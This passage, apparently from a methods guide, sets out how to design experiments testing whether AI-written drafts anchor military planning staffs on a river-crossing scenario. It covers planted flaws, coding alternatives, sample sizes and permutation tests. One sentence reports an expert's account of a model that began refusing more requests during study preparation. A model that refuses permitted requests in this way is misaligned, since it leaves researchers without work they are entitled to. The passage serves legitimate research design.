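Brender's method was designed to help staffs create options, but it also gives researchers a practical way to count them. Planners list the main risks to the mission and then find more than one general way to counter each. For example, a force can suppress enemy air defences with artillery or draw their attention elsewhere with a deception. Plans belong to different classes if they use different counters, and are variants if they use the same counter with different guns or timings.

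At the river, the main obstacle is the defended far bank. The brigade could force its way across at a ford, cross in boats where the enemy isn't looking, or threaten the enemy's supply road so that the defenders withdraw. If the southern ford is shallower but farther away, the two fords have different advantages, so they pass NATO's test and count as different classes. They would fail it on the mirrored map described earlier, where neither ford has an advantage, so an experimenter who uses that map should count a choice between them as one class with two variants and look elsewhere in the plan for real alternatives.

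Coders can make the sorting more consistent by breaking each option into its actions, such as "fix the enemy at the ford" or "move infantry by boat". *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making* defines options in this way, using 106 requests for advice on Reddit, and found that three small language models did well at proposing distinct alternatives. In RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (2026), however, a professor at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies writes that giving a model the same prompt three, six or twelve times produces that many variations on the same output. Both may be right, because asking a model for alternatives is different from repeating one request. In either case, the number of options in a model's output is a poor measure of the number of classes.

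### More options, but of a different kind

A trial with 305 MBA students at the business school INSEAD shows why the kind of option matters as well as the number. According to the working paper *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, students who had help from a language model produced more alternatives. But when the model also helped them define the problem, their alternatives had less strategic focus. This did not happen when it only helped them generate and evaluate ideas.

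Kim, Lin and Wu (2024), in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, registered what appears to be the same trial. Each student would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify possible causes, list the company's strategic options and pick the best. A computer would randomly assign students to three groups of 112, balanced by gender and by whether they had worked in consulting:

- no language model
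- a language model for both the causes and the options
- a language model for the options only.

According to the registration, Kim and colleagues planned to count the options and also record how many were strategic rather than operational, whether they excluded one another, and how many would continue the company's current strategy rather than expand or leave the business. Two coders, who would not know which group a student was in, would make these judgements independently using a rubric. A planning experiment also needs to measure the contents of a list of options separately from its length.

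The working paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. If the 305 students were split evenly, each group had about 102, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. The study could therefore have missed smaller changes in focus among the students who used the model only for options. Showing that two groups differ also requires comparing them directly, not just finding an effect in one and not in the other.

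The paper explains this by proposing that a model used early on creates "cognitive anchors" that limit the later search for solutions. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it as the best explanation of their results, so it still needs its own test. Their participants were also individuals listing options for a company. A military staff argues as a group, faces an enemy, and has to develop its options, which takes much more work than listing them.

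Still, the trial suggests varying when staffs receive AI help in a planning experiment. Some could receive it during mission analysis, and others only once they start developing courses of action. If the first group lists more courses of action but fewer distinct ways of getting past the defended bank, a simple count would wrongly show an improvement.

### Options that only the model has considered

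Suppose a language model gives a staff its preferred plan and nine alternatives. The officers read the alternatives in two minutes, spend an hour examining one that involves a boat crossing, and ignore the rest. The staff has considered two options, not ten. An option from the model should count only once someone on the staff works on it, for example by changing it, testing it or arguing about it. It should then count as much as an option the staff devised, because a model that gets a staff to examine a good alternative has widened the staff's thinking.

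The boat crossing is harder to code if an officer asks the model to wargame it and pastes the result into the briefing. The option then has details, enemy moves and a reason for rejection, but possibly no human has thought about any of them. The coder should look for a response from the staff, such as an officer questioning the assumed speed of the boats. If there is none, the staff hasn't considered the option.

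A staff may consider far fewer options than its software generates. Some tools in the DASH 2 trial produced roughly 300 options for a single problem, which an officer would need five hours to read at one minute each. People would instead look at the few that the software ranked highest. Because the ranking would determine which options they considered, an experimenter should save it along with the options.

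### Where the evidence comes from

Evaluators can get evidence of what a staff considered from four main sources, each of which misses or distorts something.

| Source | What it shows best | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and video recordings | Arguments, objections and wargame moves | They miss silent thought and conversations away from the microphones |
| Saved documents and chat logs | What officers wrote or asked the model, and when | They miss discussion and exaggerate options that the model wrote up |
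| Thinking aloud | One person's reasoning as it happens | It can slow people down and encourage them to justify each step |
| Interviews afterwards | Reasons that nobody said or wrote down | People forget, and want to seem thorough |

Software collects logs automatically, but they miss what a staff discusses away from the software. The vendor's usage data that Chapa and Cantu drew on, for example, could not capture the questions that the Marine students settled among themselves. A log would have no entries for a half-hour argument about the southern ford, which might be the most serious thinking of the day.

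Recordings are therefore the best main source for a staff, and saved documents can fill the gaps. Several microphones are better than one, because the engineer and the supply officer may discuss the boat crossing away from the group. Thinking aloud suits a person who works alone, such as a planner who sketches a first idea before joining the group, but eight officers doing it at once would talk over each other.

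Interviews should be used to check the recordings rather than to supply the count, because people are poor judges of what influenced them, as in the trolley experiments described earlier. Right after the staff hands in its order, each officer can independently write down which alternatives the staff considered and why it dropped each one. If seven of eight officers mention the boat crossing and give the same reason for dropping it, the staff probably discussed it properly. If only the officer who prepared the slide remembers it, the staff may not have seriously considered it.

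Observation can also change the count, because officers who know that somebody is counting alternatives will produce more of them. The experimenter can truthfully say that the recordings are for a study of how staffs plan, save the details for the debriefing, and record a practice mission first so that people get used to the microphones. Recording all staffs the same way helps keep the comparison fair, but staffs with a draft may feel a stronger need to look independent, which would hide some of the draft's effect.

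To check whether recording changes how staffs behave, the experimenter can leave a few randomly chosen staffs in each group unrecorded and count the alternatives in every staff's saved documents. If recorded staffs' documents contain more alternatives, recording probably changed their behaviour. If the difference appears mainly among staffs with the draft, recording also biased the comparison between groups. With only a few unrecorded staffs, the check would detect only large changes.

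### Why two people should code the record

Deciding whether a staff "argued for" an option takes judgement, so two people should code each record independently, using written rules and examples. They first have to agree on what the options are, because one coder may hear a single southern plan where the other hears two, and then their answers can't be matched up. Each coder lists the options and groups them into classes. After the experimenter records how often they disagreed, the coders settle on one list and look for the four signs separately.

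Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance introduced earlier, suits yes-or-no signs. Suppose two coders judge whether the staffs tested each of 60 options against the enemy's likely moves. Both say yes for 30 options and both say no for 20, and each says yes alone for five. They agree on 50 of 60, or 83%. Each coder said yes to 35 of the 60, so the agreement expected by chance is

(35/60)² + (25/60)² = 0.51,

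and kappa is (0.83 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.66. The experimenter should report a separate kappa for each sign, because coders may agree well on whether a test took place and poorly on whether anybody meant an argument seriously.

Ideally the coders wouldn't know which staffs had a draft. This was easier in the INSEAD trial, where coders could read lists of options, than it is with recordings of officers who keep mentioning "the AI plan". An assistant can prepare transcripts that replace such phrases with "the plan", but the conversation will sometimes still reveal whether a staff had a draft. So the coders, like the judges of finished plans, should guess each staff's group at the end.

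### The effective number of alternatives

A staff that spends nine hours on one option and ten minutes on each of two others has not considered three options equally. The effective number of alternatives gives less weight to options that received little attention. If pᵢ is the share of the staff's time spent on option i, then

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy, which measures how evenly the staff spread its time. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into a number of options, N. N is 1 if the staff spends all its time on one option and 3 if it divides its time equally among three. Ecologists use the same formula to count species while giving rare ones less weight.

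Suppose a staff spends 80% of its time on the northern crossing, 10% on the southern one and 10% on the boats. The entropy is

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639,

and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The staff spread its attention about as widely as one that divided its time evenly between two options.

| Share of time on three options | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.1 |
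| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.9 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 2.6 |
| One third each | 3.0 |

Two throwaway alternatives that each took 1% of the time together add only 0.1, so the formula discounts them and nobody has to judge what the staff intended. Another common formula, 1 / Σ pᵢ², discounts small shares more heavily and gives 1.5 for the 80–10–10 split. Either formula will do if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the data.

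The calculation should use classes of solution. If a staff spends 40% of its time on a dawn crossing in the north, 40% on a midnight crossing in the north and 20% on the boats, counting each plan separately gives an effective number of 2.9. Treating the two northern plans as one class gives shares of 80% and 20%, which lowers the effective number to 1.6.

Coders can get the shares by marking which option the staff is working on in each five-minute block of the recording. They should count each officer's time separately when officers split up, and leave out time spent on work that applies to every option, such as studying the river. The U.S. Army's guide allows a staff to plan in separate teams, one for each option, whose members don't know what the other teams are doing. Three equal teams would give an effective number of 3 even if nobody compared their plans. The experimenter should therefore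 either let each staff choose its planning method and record the choice, or have every staff use the same method.

### What time shares miss

Time is an imperfect measure of thought. An option may take longer because it is complicated, the officer drawing it is slow, or the software crashed, and a decisive objection can take only 30 seconds. Time also doesn't show whether the staff examined an alternative before settling on the northern crossing or added it the night before the briefing to increase the count. The four signs help with this, so it makes sense to report how many options met the rule alongside the effective number.

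Comparing staffs with and without a draft raises a more serious problem, because the draft replaces work on one option. Suppose a staff without a draft spends eight hours on the northern crossing and two on the southern one, which gives an effective number of 1.6. A staff given the northern draft has much of that plan already written, so it spends three hours on the northern crossing and two on the southern one, and finishes early. Its shares are 60% and 40%, which gives an effective number of 2.0. Both staffs spent two hours on the southern crossing, but the second seems more open-minded because it spent less time on the northern one.

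The experimenter can deal with this by reporting the hours spent on alternatives as well as the shares, or by counting only the time spent testing, comparing and arguing about options, not writing them up. The second method is better if the coders can tell these activities apart, because the draft mostly saves writing time. Neither is perfect, since officers often notice problems while filling in a matrix.

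### A low count is not itself a fault

A skilled planner may rightly consider only one option. An officer who has planned a dozen river crossings might see at once that the northern ford will do, and spend the day improving that plan instead of writing two weaker ones just to have alternatives. The Army guide similarly allows a commander who is short of time to direct the staff to a particular option. So the effective number has no cutoff below which a staff has failed, and ranking staffs by it would reward them for adding options just to raise their scores.

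What matters is how much the draft changes the number, which the experimenter can find by comparing randomly assigned groups. Here are some invented averages:

| Staffs | Without a draft | With a draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Less experienced | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 |

Experienced and less experienced staffs look almost the same when both have the draft. Comparing them with staffs that had no draft shows that the draft sharply narrowed the search of the less experienced staffs but changed nothing for the experienced ones, who would have concentrated on one option anyway.

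Even then, the facts in the draft may justify the narrowing. If less experienced staffs that receive only the fact sheet described earlier also average 1.4, the facts probably caused the narrowing. If their average stays near 2.2, the finished plan narrowed the search.

A high number doesn't prove careful thought either, since most of the airline pilots with automatic suggestions explored another kind of route and several still took the poor one. The average effective number can also stay the same while the alternatives change. Suppose it is 1.9 in both groups, but 12 of 20 staffs without the draft seriously considered crossing by boat, compared with four of 20 with it. The draft would have reduced the share that considered boats by 40 percentage points without changing the average. The experimenter should therefore also report how many staffs in each group seriously considered each class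 of solution.

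## Combining the measures in one experiment

Each of the four measures can give a result that looks like anchoring but has another cause. A staff may keep an arbitrary feature of the draft because changing it gains nothing, miss a flaw because time ran out, write a plan that resembles the draft because the draft was good, or consider few alternatives because it needed only one. An experimenter can rule out more of these explanations by taking all four measures from the same staffs. The design below is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run it on military staffs.

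### One complete design

Each staff has five officers, one each for operations, intelligence, artillery, engineering and supply. All staffs plan the river crossing on the mirrored map, with the same orders and eight hours to finish. Each staff is randomly assigned to one of three groups, which receive no draft, a northern draft or a southern draft.

The two drafts differ in three arbitrary features: which ford the main force uses, whether the feint comes before or after the artillery fires, and which of two identical tank companies leads. Both contain the same four planted flaws. Tanks cross a weak bridge on the approach march, the supply road is unguarded, the enemy reserve is shown in yesterday's position, and one column's travel time is 45 minutes too short. None of these flaws depends on the choice of ford, so the experimenter can combine the groups that received each draft when counting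 how many flaws remain in the staffs' final plans.

After each staff hands in its order, the officers get the original draft back and have 30 minutes to list its errors. Coders who don't know which staff had which draft then record the arbitrary features, the surviving flaws, the similarity to each draft and the alternatives considered. The decision table used to measure similarity should leave out the flawed entries. Otherwise a staff that fixed all four flaws and kept everything else would seem to have moved away from the draft.

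Officers in the no-draft group may secretly ask a language model for a plan. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running trials of AI assistance, and several expected this kind of cheating. They suggested restricted laptops and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The main analysis should still count a staff that confesses as a no-draft staff, because dropping it would undo the random assignment. A second analysis can exclude such staffs to see whether the result changes.

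### Why the staff is the unit of analysis

Five officers who write one plan together produce one result. If their order sends tanks over the weak bridge, that counts as one surviving flaw, no matter how many officers signed the order.

Counting officers instead of staffs can make a chance result look like a real effect. Suppose three of four staffs with the northern draft cross in the north, and one of four with the southern draft does. If the drafts had no influence, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time (p = 0.49). An analyst who counts each staff's five officers separately would compare 15 of 20 with 5 of 20 and get a p-value of 0.004.

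Even answers that officers give separately, such as questionnaire ratings, are not independent after a day of planning together. In *Writing Alone or Together*, police officers wrote individual reports of an incident before some of them wrote a joint one. The amount of information in partners' individual reports correlated at 0.43 when they had been through the same event, so the researchers analysed pairs. *What interdependence can tell us about collaborative learning* compared individual and pair analyses of the same data from learners who worked in pairs. Treating the learners as individuals gave smaller p-values, which overstated the evidence. Averaging each pair's scores gave larger standardized effects, because it removed the differences between partners. An experimenter who takes an effect size from a study of individuals may therefore expect the wrong effect for staffs.

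Few studies of whole teams are available to draw on. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers and found that researchers strongly preferred to study teams of one person and one AI system.

### How many staffs the experiment needs

Suppose 10% of staffs without a draft make a certain error, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% among staffs whose draft contains it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *Statistical primer* gives the number of staffs per group as

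n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.10 and 0.40,

n = (1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.574)² / 0.09 ≈ 31.5,

or 32 staffs per group. Two groups of five-officer staffs would need 320 officers. A simpler formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives 29 staffs per group, which shows how approximate these figures are.

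Planting four flaws in each draft reduces the number of staffs, because each one then provides four results. Those results are partly redundant, since a staff that checks the bridge limit will probably also check the travel times. The design effect measures how much this redundancy raises the number of results needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of flaws per staff and ρ is the correlation between results from the same staff. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs 32 × 1.6 = 51.2 results, which 13 staffs can supply. Two groups would need 130 officers instead of 320. The question also changes slightly, because the experiment now detects a rise in the average survival of four flaws, not of one in particular.

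The saving depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess.

| Correlation between flaws on one staff | Design effect | Staffs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 32 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20 for students taught in the same group. A staff's results on flaws in the same draft could be much more strongly correlated. If some staffs check the whole draft and others check none of it, the correlation is close to 1, and testing four flaws provides little more information than testing one.

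More flaws per draft make officers more suspicious, so one or two are safer. With two flaws and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 20 staffs. Increasing the number of flaws from four to eight would reduce each group by only three more staffs, so four seems a reasonable limit. The experimenter can give a few extra staffs a draft with just one of the flaws to check whether that flaw remains in the plan more often when it appears alone.

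The third group brings the total to 39 staffs, or 195 officers. With 13 staffs per draft, the experiment can reliably detect only a pull of about 0.5 or more on the choice of ford. Averaging the three arbitrary features lowers that threshold to about 0.36, again assuming a correlation of 0.2.

### Is a rise of 30 points too much to expect?

Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter. A commander might care about a rise from 10% to 25%, and detecting that would take about 40 staffs per group, even with four flaws per staff. They also warn against using a small pilot to estimate the expected effect, because the estimate would be unreliable. A pilot is more useful for measuring how often staffs make each error without a draft.

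*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies in a young field can set bad precedents. In the example with four flaws, that threshold would raise the number of staffs needed per group from 13 to 22.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour and should not aim for statistical power. That is good advice for someone who can recruit only four staffs, because recordings of them at work may reveal problems nobody had thought to measure. But an experimenter who wants to claim that the AI draft changed the staffs' plans still needs a large enough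 comparison group.

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. That many officers would make only 22 staffs of five.

### Cheaper designs and what they cost

Each staff can plan several scenarios, with a draft for some and none for others. The experimenter then compares each staff with itself, which removes lasting differences between strong and weak staffs. If σ² is the variance of one score and r is the correlation between a staff's scores in two scenarios, the variance of the difference between them is

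2σ²(1 − r).

If each staff's two scores correlate at r = 0.5, about seven staffs that each plan twice could replace 26 that plan once. The formula behind this estimate is rough for so few staffs, so nine or ten would be safer. Each staff would have to give up two days instead of one.

Experimenters have to balance the order of scenarios and conditions. Hayes and colleagues did this in the Weasel experiment with a lattice design that needed 18 people instead of 36. Balancing cancels practice effects that are the same in every condition, but not carry-over, where one condition changes how a staff behaves in the next.

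Carry-over is likely with planted flaws, because each error a staff finds makes it more careful with later drafts. If staffs kept 40% of the flaws in their first draft, 25% in their second and 15% in their third, the average would be 27%, well below the 40% for a staff new to the experiment. Carry-over can also affect the no-draft condition, if a staff that has seen a well-organised draft copies its checklist when it later plans without a draft.

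To limit carry-over between scenarios, the experimenter can measure only arbitrary features in the early scenarios, using drafts without planted flaws. In the last scenario, the experimenter again randomly chooses which staffs get a draft, and only these drafts contain flaws. Measuring the effect of flaws then requires more staffs, because each staff produces only one plan for that measure, either with a flawed draft or without a draft. The experimenter can also check for carry-over by analysing each staff's first scenario separately.

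Students are cheaper than serving staffs. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Majors at a staff college are probably a reasonable substitute for a brigade staff. Cadets are a poor one because they may forget the supply-road guard so often without a draft that a draft can hardly increase the error rate. Including a few serving staffs in the no-draft group would show whether students make the same errors at similar rates. Testing whether drafts affect students and serving officers differently would take about four times the usual sample, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

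Using three officers per staff instead of five would also reduce the number of officers needed for two groups of 13 staffs from 130 to 78, but fewer people would check each draft. If each officer has a 50% chance of noticing the bridge error, as assumed earlier, a three-officer team misses it 12.5% of the time, compared with 3% for a five-officer team. Results from three-officer teams could therefore exaggerate how many flaws a full staff would miss. A team without an engineer might also have nobody who would think to look up the bridge limit.

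### Permutation tests for a small number of staffs

Nugent and Kleinman (2021) warn in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* that two standard statistical tests may give the wrong rate of false positives in trials that randomize only a few whole groups. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) report in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* that the risk is raised even with a medium number of groups.

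A permutation test avoids much of this problem because it relies only on the random assignment. The analyst starts by assuming that the draft had no effect on any staff. Each staff would then have kept the same number of flaws in either group, so the analyst can calculate the result under every other possible assignment.

Suppose the final orders of four staffs with a draft contain 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the flaws, and those of four staffs without a draft contain 1, 0, 0 and 0. The averages are 2 and 0.25, a gap of 1.75. Eight staffs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. Two of these give a gap of 1.75 in this direction, because the two staffs with one flaw each can swap places, and two more give the same gap in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057.

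The number of possible assignments also limits how small the p-value can be. With three staffs per group, there are 20 possible assignments, so even the most extreme result gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four per group the minimum is 0.029, and reaching 0.005 takes at least six. Thirteen per group allow more than ten million assignments, and a computer can try a random sample of them.

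The test has to follow the experimenter's actual assignment procedure. *Agricultural Extension Messages Using Video on Portable Devices Increased Knowledge* reports a trial of training videos for potato farmers in Uganda that assigned farmers within matched blocks of four. Its test therefore reshuffled farmers only within those blocks, which gave six possible assignments per block. If an experimenter pairs staffs by experience and tosses a coin for each pair, the test should swap staffs only within pairs.

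Chance can easily produce unequal groups when there are few staffs. *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests*, an analysis of methods for a trial on addiction in U.S. communities, describes one remedy. The researchers recruit every community first, decide how much imbalance they will tolerate, list the assignments that meet this limit, and choose one at random. An experimenter could use this method to balance staffs on experience and familiarity with AI. The permutation test then has to use only the assignments on that list. If only 20 of the 70 assignments for eight staffs are acceptable, the smallest possible two-sided p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.10.

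### Registering one primary measure

An experiment with four measures is more likely to find an effect by chance than an experiment with one. If the drafts had no influence and the measures were independent, at least one measure would be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Testing each flaw, feature and type of officer separately would raise that rate further.

The experimenter should therefore register one primary measure before the first staff arrives. In this design, the measure is the share of the four planted flaws that appear in the final order. The main comparison is between all staffs that had a draft and those that had none. The sample size is based on this measure, and coding it takes less judgement than coding similarity or alternatives. Writing out the eventual claim with the numbers left blank can also help: "Among five-officer staffs planning this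 crossing for eight hours, receiving a draft raised the share of planted flaws in the final order by __ percentage points, compared with no draft."

The registration should also contain the coding rules, the flaws, the weights in the decision table and the planned test. Officers might find a public registration and learn about the flaws, so the experimenter should keep it private until the last staff has finished.

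The other measures help to explain the primary result, and the experimenter should report all of them. If the experimenter also wants to draw firm conclusions from them, the tests need a correction for multiple testing. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% for four tests. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for P-values and confidence intervals* (Watson, Akinyemi and Hemming, 2023) adapts this and two other corrections to permutation tests for trials that randomize whole groups.

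### An invented set of results

The table shows results that the full design might produce with 13 staffs in each group.

| Measure | No draft | Northern draft | Southern draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the final orders | 5 of 52 | 20 of 52 | 22 of 52 |
| Other provable errors per staff | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Staffs crossing in the north | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Average similarity to the draft | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
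| Effective number of alternatives | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hours spent testing alternatives | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

For the no-draft group, the similarity score is the average of its similarity to the two drafts.

The primary result is that staffs with a draft left 42 of 104 flaws (40%) uncorrected, while staffs without one made the same errors in 5 of 52 cases (10%). The difference is 31 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 46 if the correlation within staffs is 0.2.

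The choice of ford supports the same conclusion, and merit can't explain that choice on the mirrored map. The northern draft raised the share of staffs crossing at the northern ford from 54% to 77%, and the southern draft lowered it to 31%. The pull is the difference between the shares under the two drafts, 0.46, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time.

The similarity scores give a pull of (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, but some of this pull probably reflects good ideas in the draft. Staffs with a draft also spent about half as long testing alternatives. This is better evidence of a narrower search than the fall in the effective number. Together, these results would be strong evidence that staffs anchored on the drafts.

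Staffs with a draft kept 1.2 more planted flaws on average, but they also made 1.4 fewer errors of other kinds. This doesn't show that drafts reduce errors overall, because the experimenter chose how many flaws to plant. But the table suggests that banning drafts could cause some errors as well as prevent others.

Staffs can differ widely even when the average stays the same. Suppose nine of the 26 staffs with a draft kept all four flaws, three kept two, and 14 kept none. The total is still 42, but the correlation within staffs is above 0.8, and the confidence interval widens to about 10 to 51 points. Most staffs would have checked the draft well, while about a third would have hardly checked it. The commander would need to find out what those nine had in common, such as an absent engineer or a late start.

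### What different patterns suggest

Other combinations of results would point to other explanations. In the table below, "high" and "low" mean relative to staffs without a draft.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity, flaws removed | Informed adoption | The flaws were too easy |
| High similarity, flaws kept, few alternatives | Anchoring, with little examination of the draft | Too little time to check or correct anything |
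| Low similarity in wording, flaws kept | Superficial rewriting | The staff replaced other parts but missed the flawed ones |
| Arbitrary features kept, many alternatives explored | A harmless default | The staff explored alternatives only after settling on the draft |
| Flaws removed, arbitrary features kept, few alternatives | Careful checking of details within the draft's main idea | The staff saw that the alternatives were no better |
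| Low similarity, flaws removed, arbitrary features dropped | The staff mostly planned independently | Distrust of AI, or suspicion about the flaws |

Superficial rewriting is easiest to recognise when the experimenter measures wording and decisions separately. If the final plan's wording differs greatly from the AI draft's, but its decisions are similar and the flaws remain, the staff changed little besides the wording.

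A staff that removes every flaw from the draft but considers few alternatives could easily be mistaken for a model of good practice. If this pattern is common, a commander who wants staffs to consider more options should ask them for a second kind of crossing. Telling them to check the draft more carefully would only make them better at finding flaws, which they already do well.

Like the average pull, these patterns describe groups of staffs and can't diagnose an individual one.

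### Time pressure and the commander's preference

A quiet classroom with a generous deadline may make staffs look more careful than they would be in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the absence of time pressure, distractions and organisational context among the reasons results may not carry over to real work. The experimenter can schedule interruptions, such as a request for a progress report after three hours, as long as every staff gets the same ones.

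A pilot can be used to set a deadline that gives staffs without a draft just enough time to finish. If the deadline is much shorter, they will hand in incomplete plans. Suppose 80% of them then leave out the supply-road guard, compared with 55% when they have enough time. If 85% of staffs given a draft without the guard also leave it out under either deadline, the difference between the two groups falls from 30 percentage points to 5, even though the draft's influence is no weaker.

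In the main experiment, the person playing the commander should state no preference, because a preference for the north could send every staff there and hide the effect of the draft. Real commanders often make their preferences clear, so a follow-up can assign the commander a preference at random, independently of the draft. The draft then agrees with the commander for half the staffs. If nearly all staffs follow the commander when the two conflict, the draft matters mainly when the commander has no strong view. In practice the two may rarely conflict, because staffs can put the commander's guidance into the prompt.

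### When the model changes

The models used in an experiment can change before it ends. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In the 2026 study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the researchers chose to add Claude Opus 4 when its developer released it halfway through data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

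Printed drafts avoid this problem. The experimenter should archive the exact drafts from before and after planting the flaws, along with the prompts, the model's name, version and settings, and the date.

Results can still become outdated. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) points out that a trial can remain valid for the version it tested while telling us less and less about the version people now use. It also notes that a system's broader functions may change more slowly than its underlying model. By analogy, how often tanks end up on the weak bridge may soon matter little, while staffs' tendency to keep a draft's main idea may last longer.

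An archive of the drafts lets later researchers test whether officers' checking or the drafts' influence has changed. If they give the old drafts to new but otherwise similar staffs and fewer planted flaws remain in their plans, officers have probably become better at checking AI's work. To test whether newer drafts influence staffs differently, researchers can randomly give some staffs an old draft and others a new one with the same planted flaws.

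### Drafts that staffs revise in dialogue

In ordinary use, officers question the model and ask for new versions, so each staff sees a different draft, partly shaped by its own questions. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) discusses a similar problem in collaborative writing. When a person and a model take turns editing, the text can vary in so many ways that it is unclear which effect to estimate. The paper proposes a measure for changes in style, but a planning experiment needs one for changes in decisions.

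The simplest solution is to randomize only whether a staff has access to the model and compare the final plans of the two groups. This measures the total effect of access, including any benefit from asking questions. Comparing staffs that asked many questions with staffs that asked few would be misleading, because more careful staffs may ask more.

To measure pull, the experimenter can randomize the model's starting preference. A hidden instruction tells the model to suggest the northern ford to half the staffs and the southern ford to the others whenever it rates the two fords equally. The staffs then talk freely with the model, and the experimenter saves every message. The experiment on opinionated writing assistants described earlier used a similar method to vary the model's preference.

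Suppose the model suggests the north to 12 of 13 staffs under the northern instruction and to 2 of 13 under the southern one, because some staffs ask for a particular ford first. Nine staffs in the northern group and five in the southern group finally cross there. The instruction caused ten more staffs to see a northern suggestion and four more to cross in the north. Among staffs whose suggestion depended on the instruction, the pull is therefore

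(9 − 5) / (12 − 2) = 0.40.

This assumes that the instruction affects the final plan only through the ford the model suggests. That would be false if, for example, the model also described the northern banks more favourably, so the experimenter should check the saved conversations for such differences.

Planted flaws are harder to control when the staff revises the plan in conversation with the model. The experimenter can put the flaws in a fixed first draft, but the model may correct the weak bridge while answering an officer's question about something else. Coders should record whether the last version the staff saw still contained the flaw, and who noticed it first. They should credit the staff for asking if an officer had the model check the plan against the orders and that check found the bridge error.

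Another proposed design separates a draft's influence on a staff from the staff's influence on the draft. One staff develops a draft in conversation with the AI, and the experimenter gives the last version to a second staff that had no part in writing it. If the second staff's plan is closer to that draft than the plans of staffs given no draft, the reason can't be that its own questions shaped the draft. The first staff's plan will probably be closer still, partly because the draft already contained that staff's ideas.
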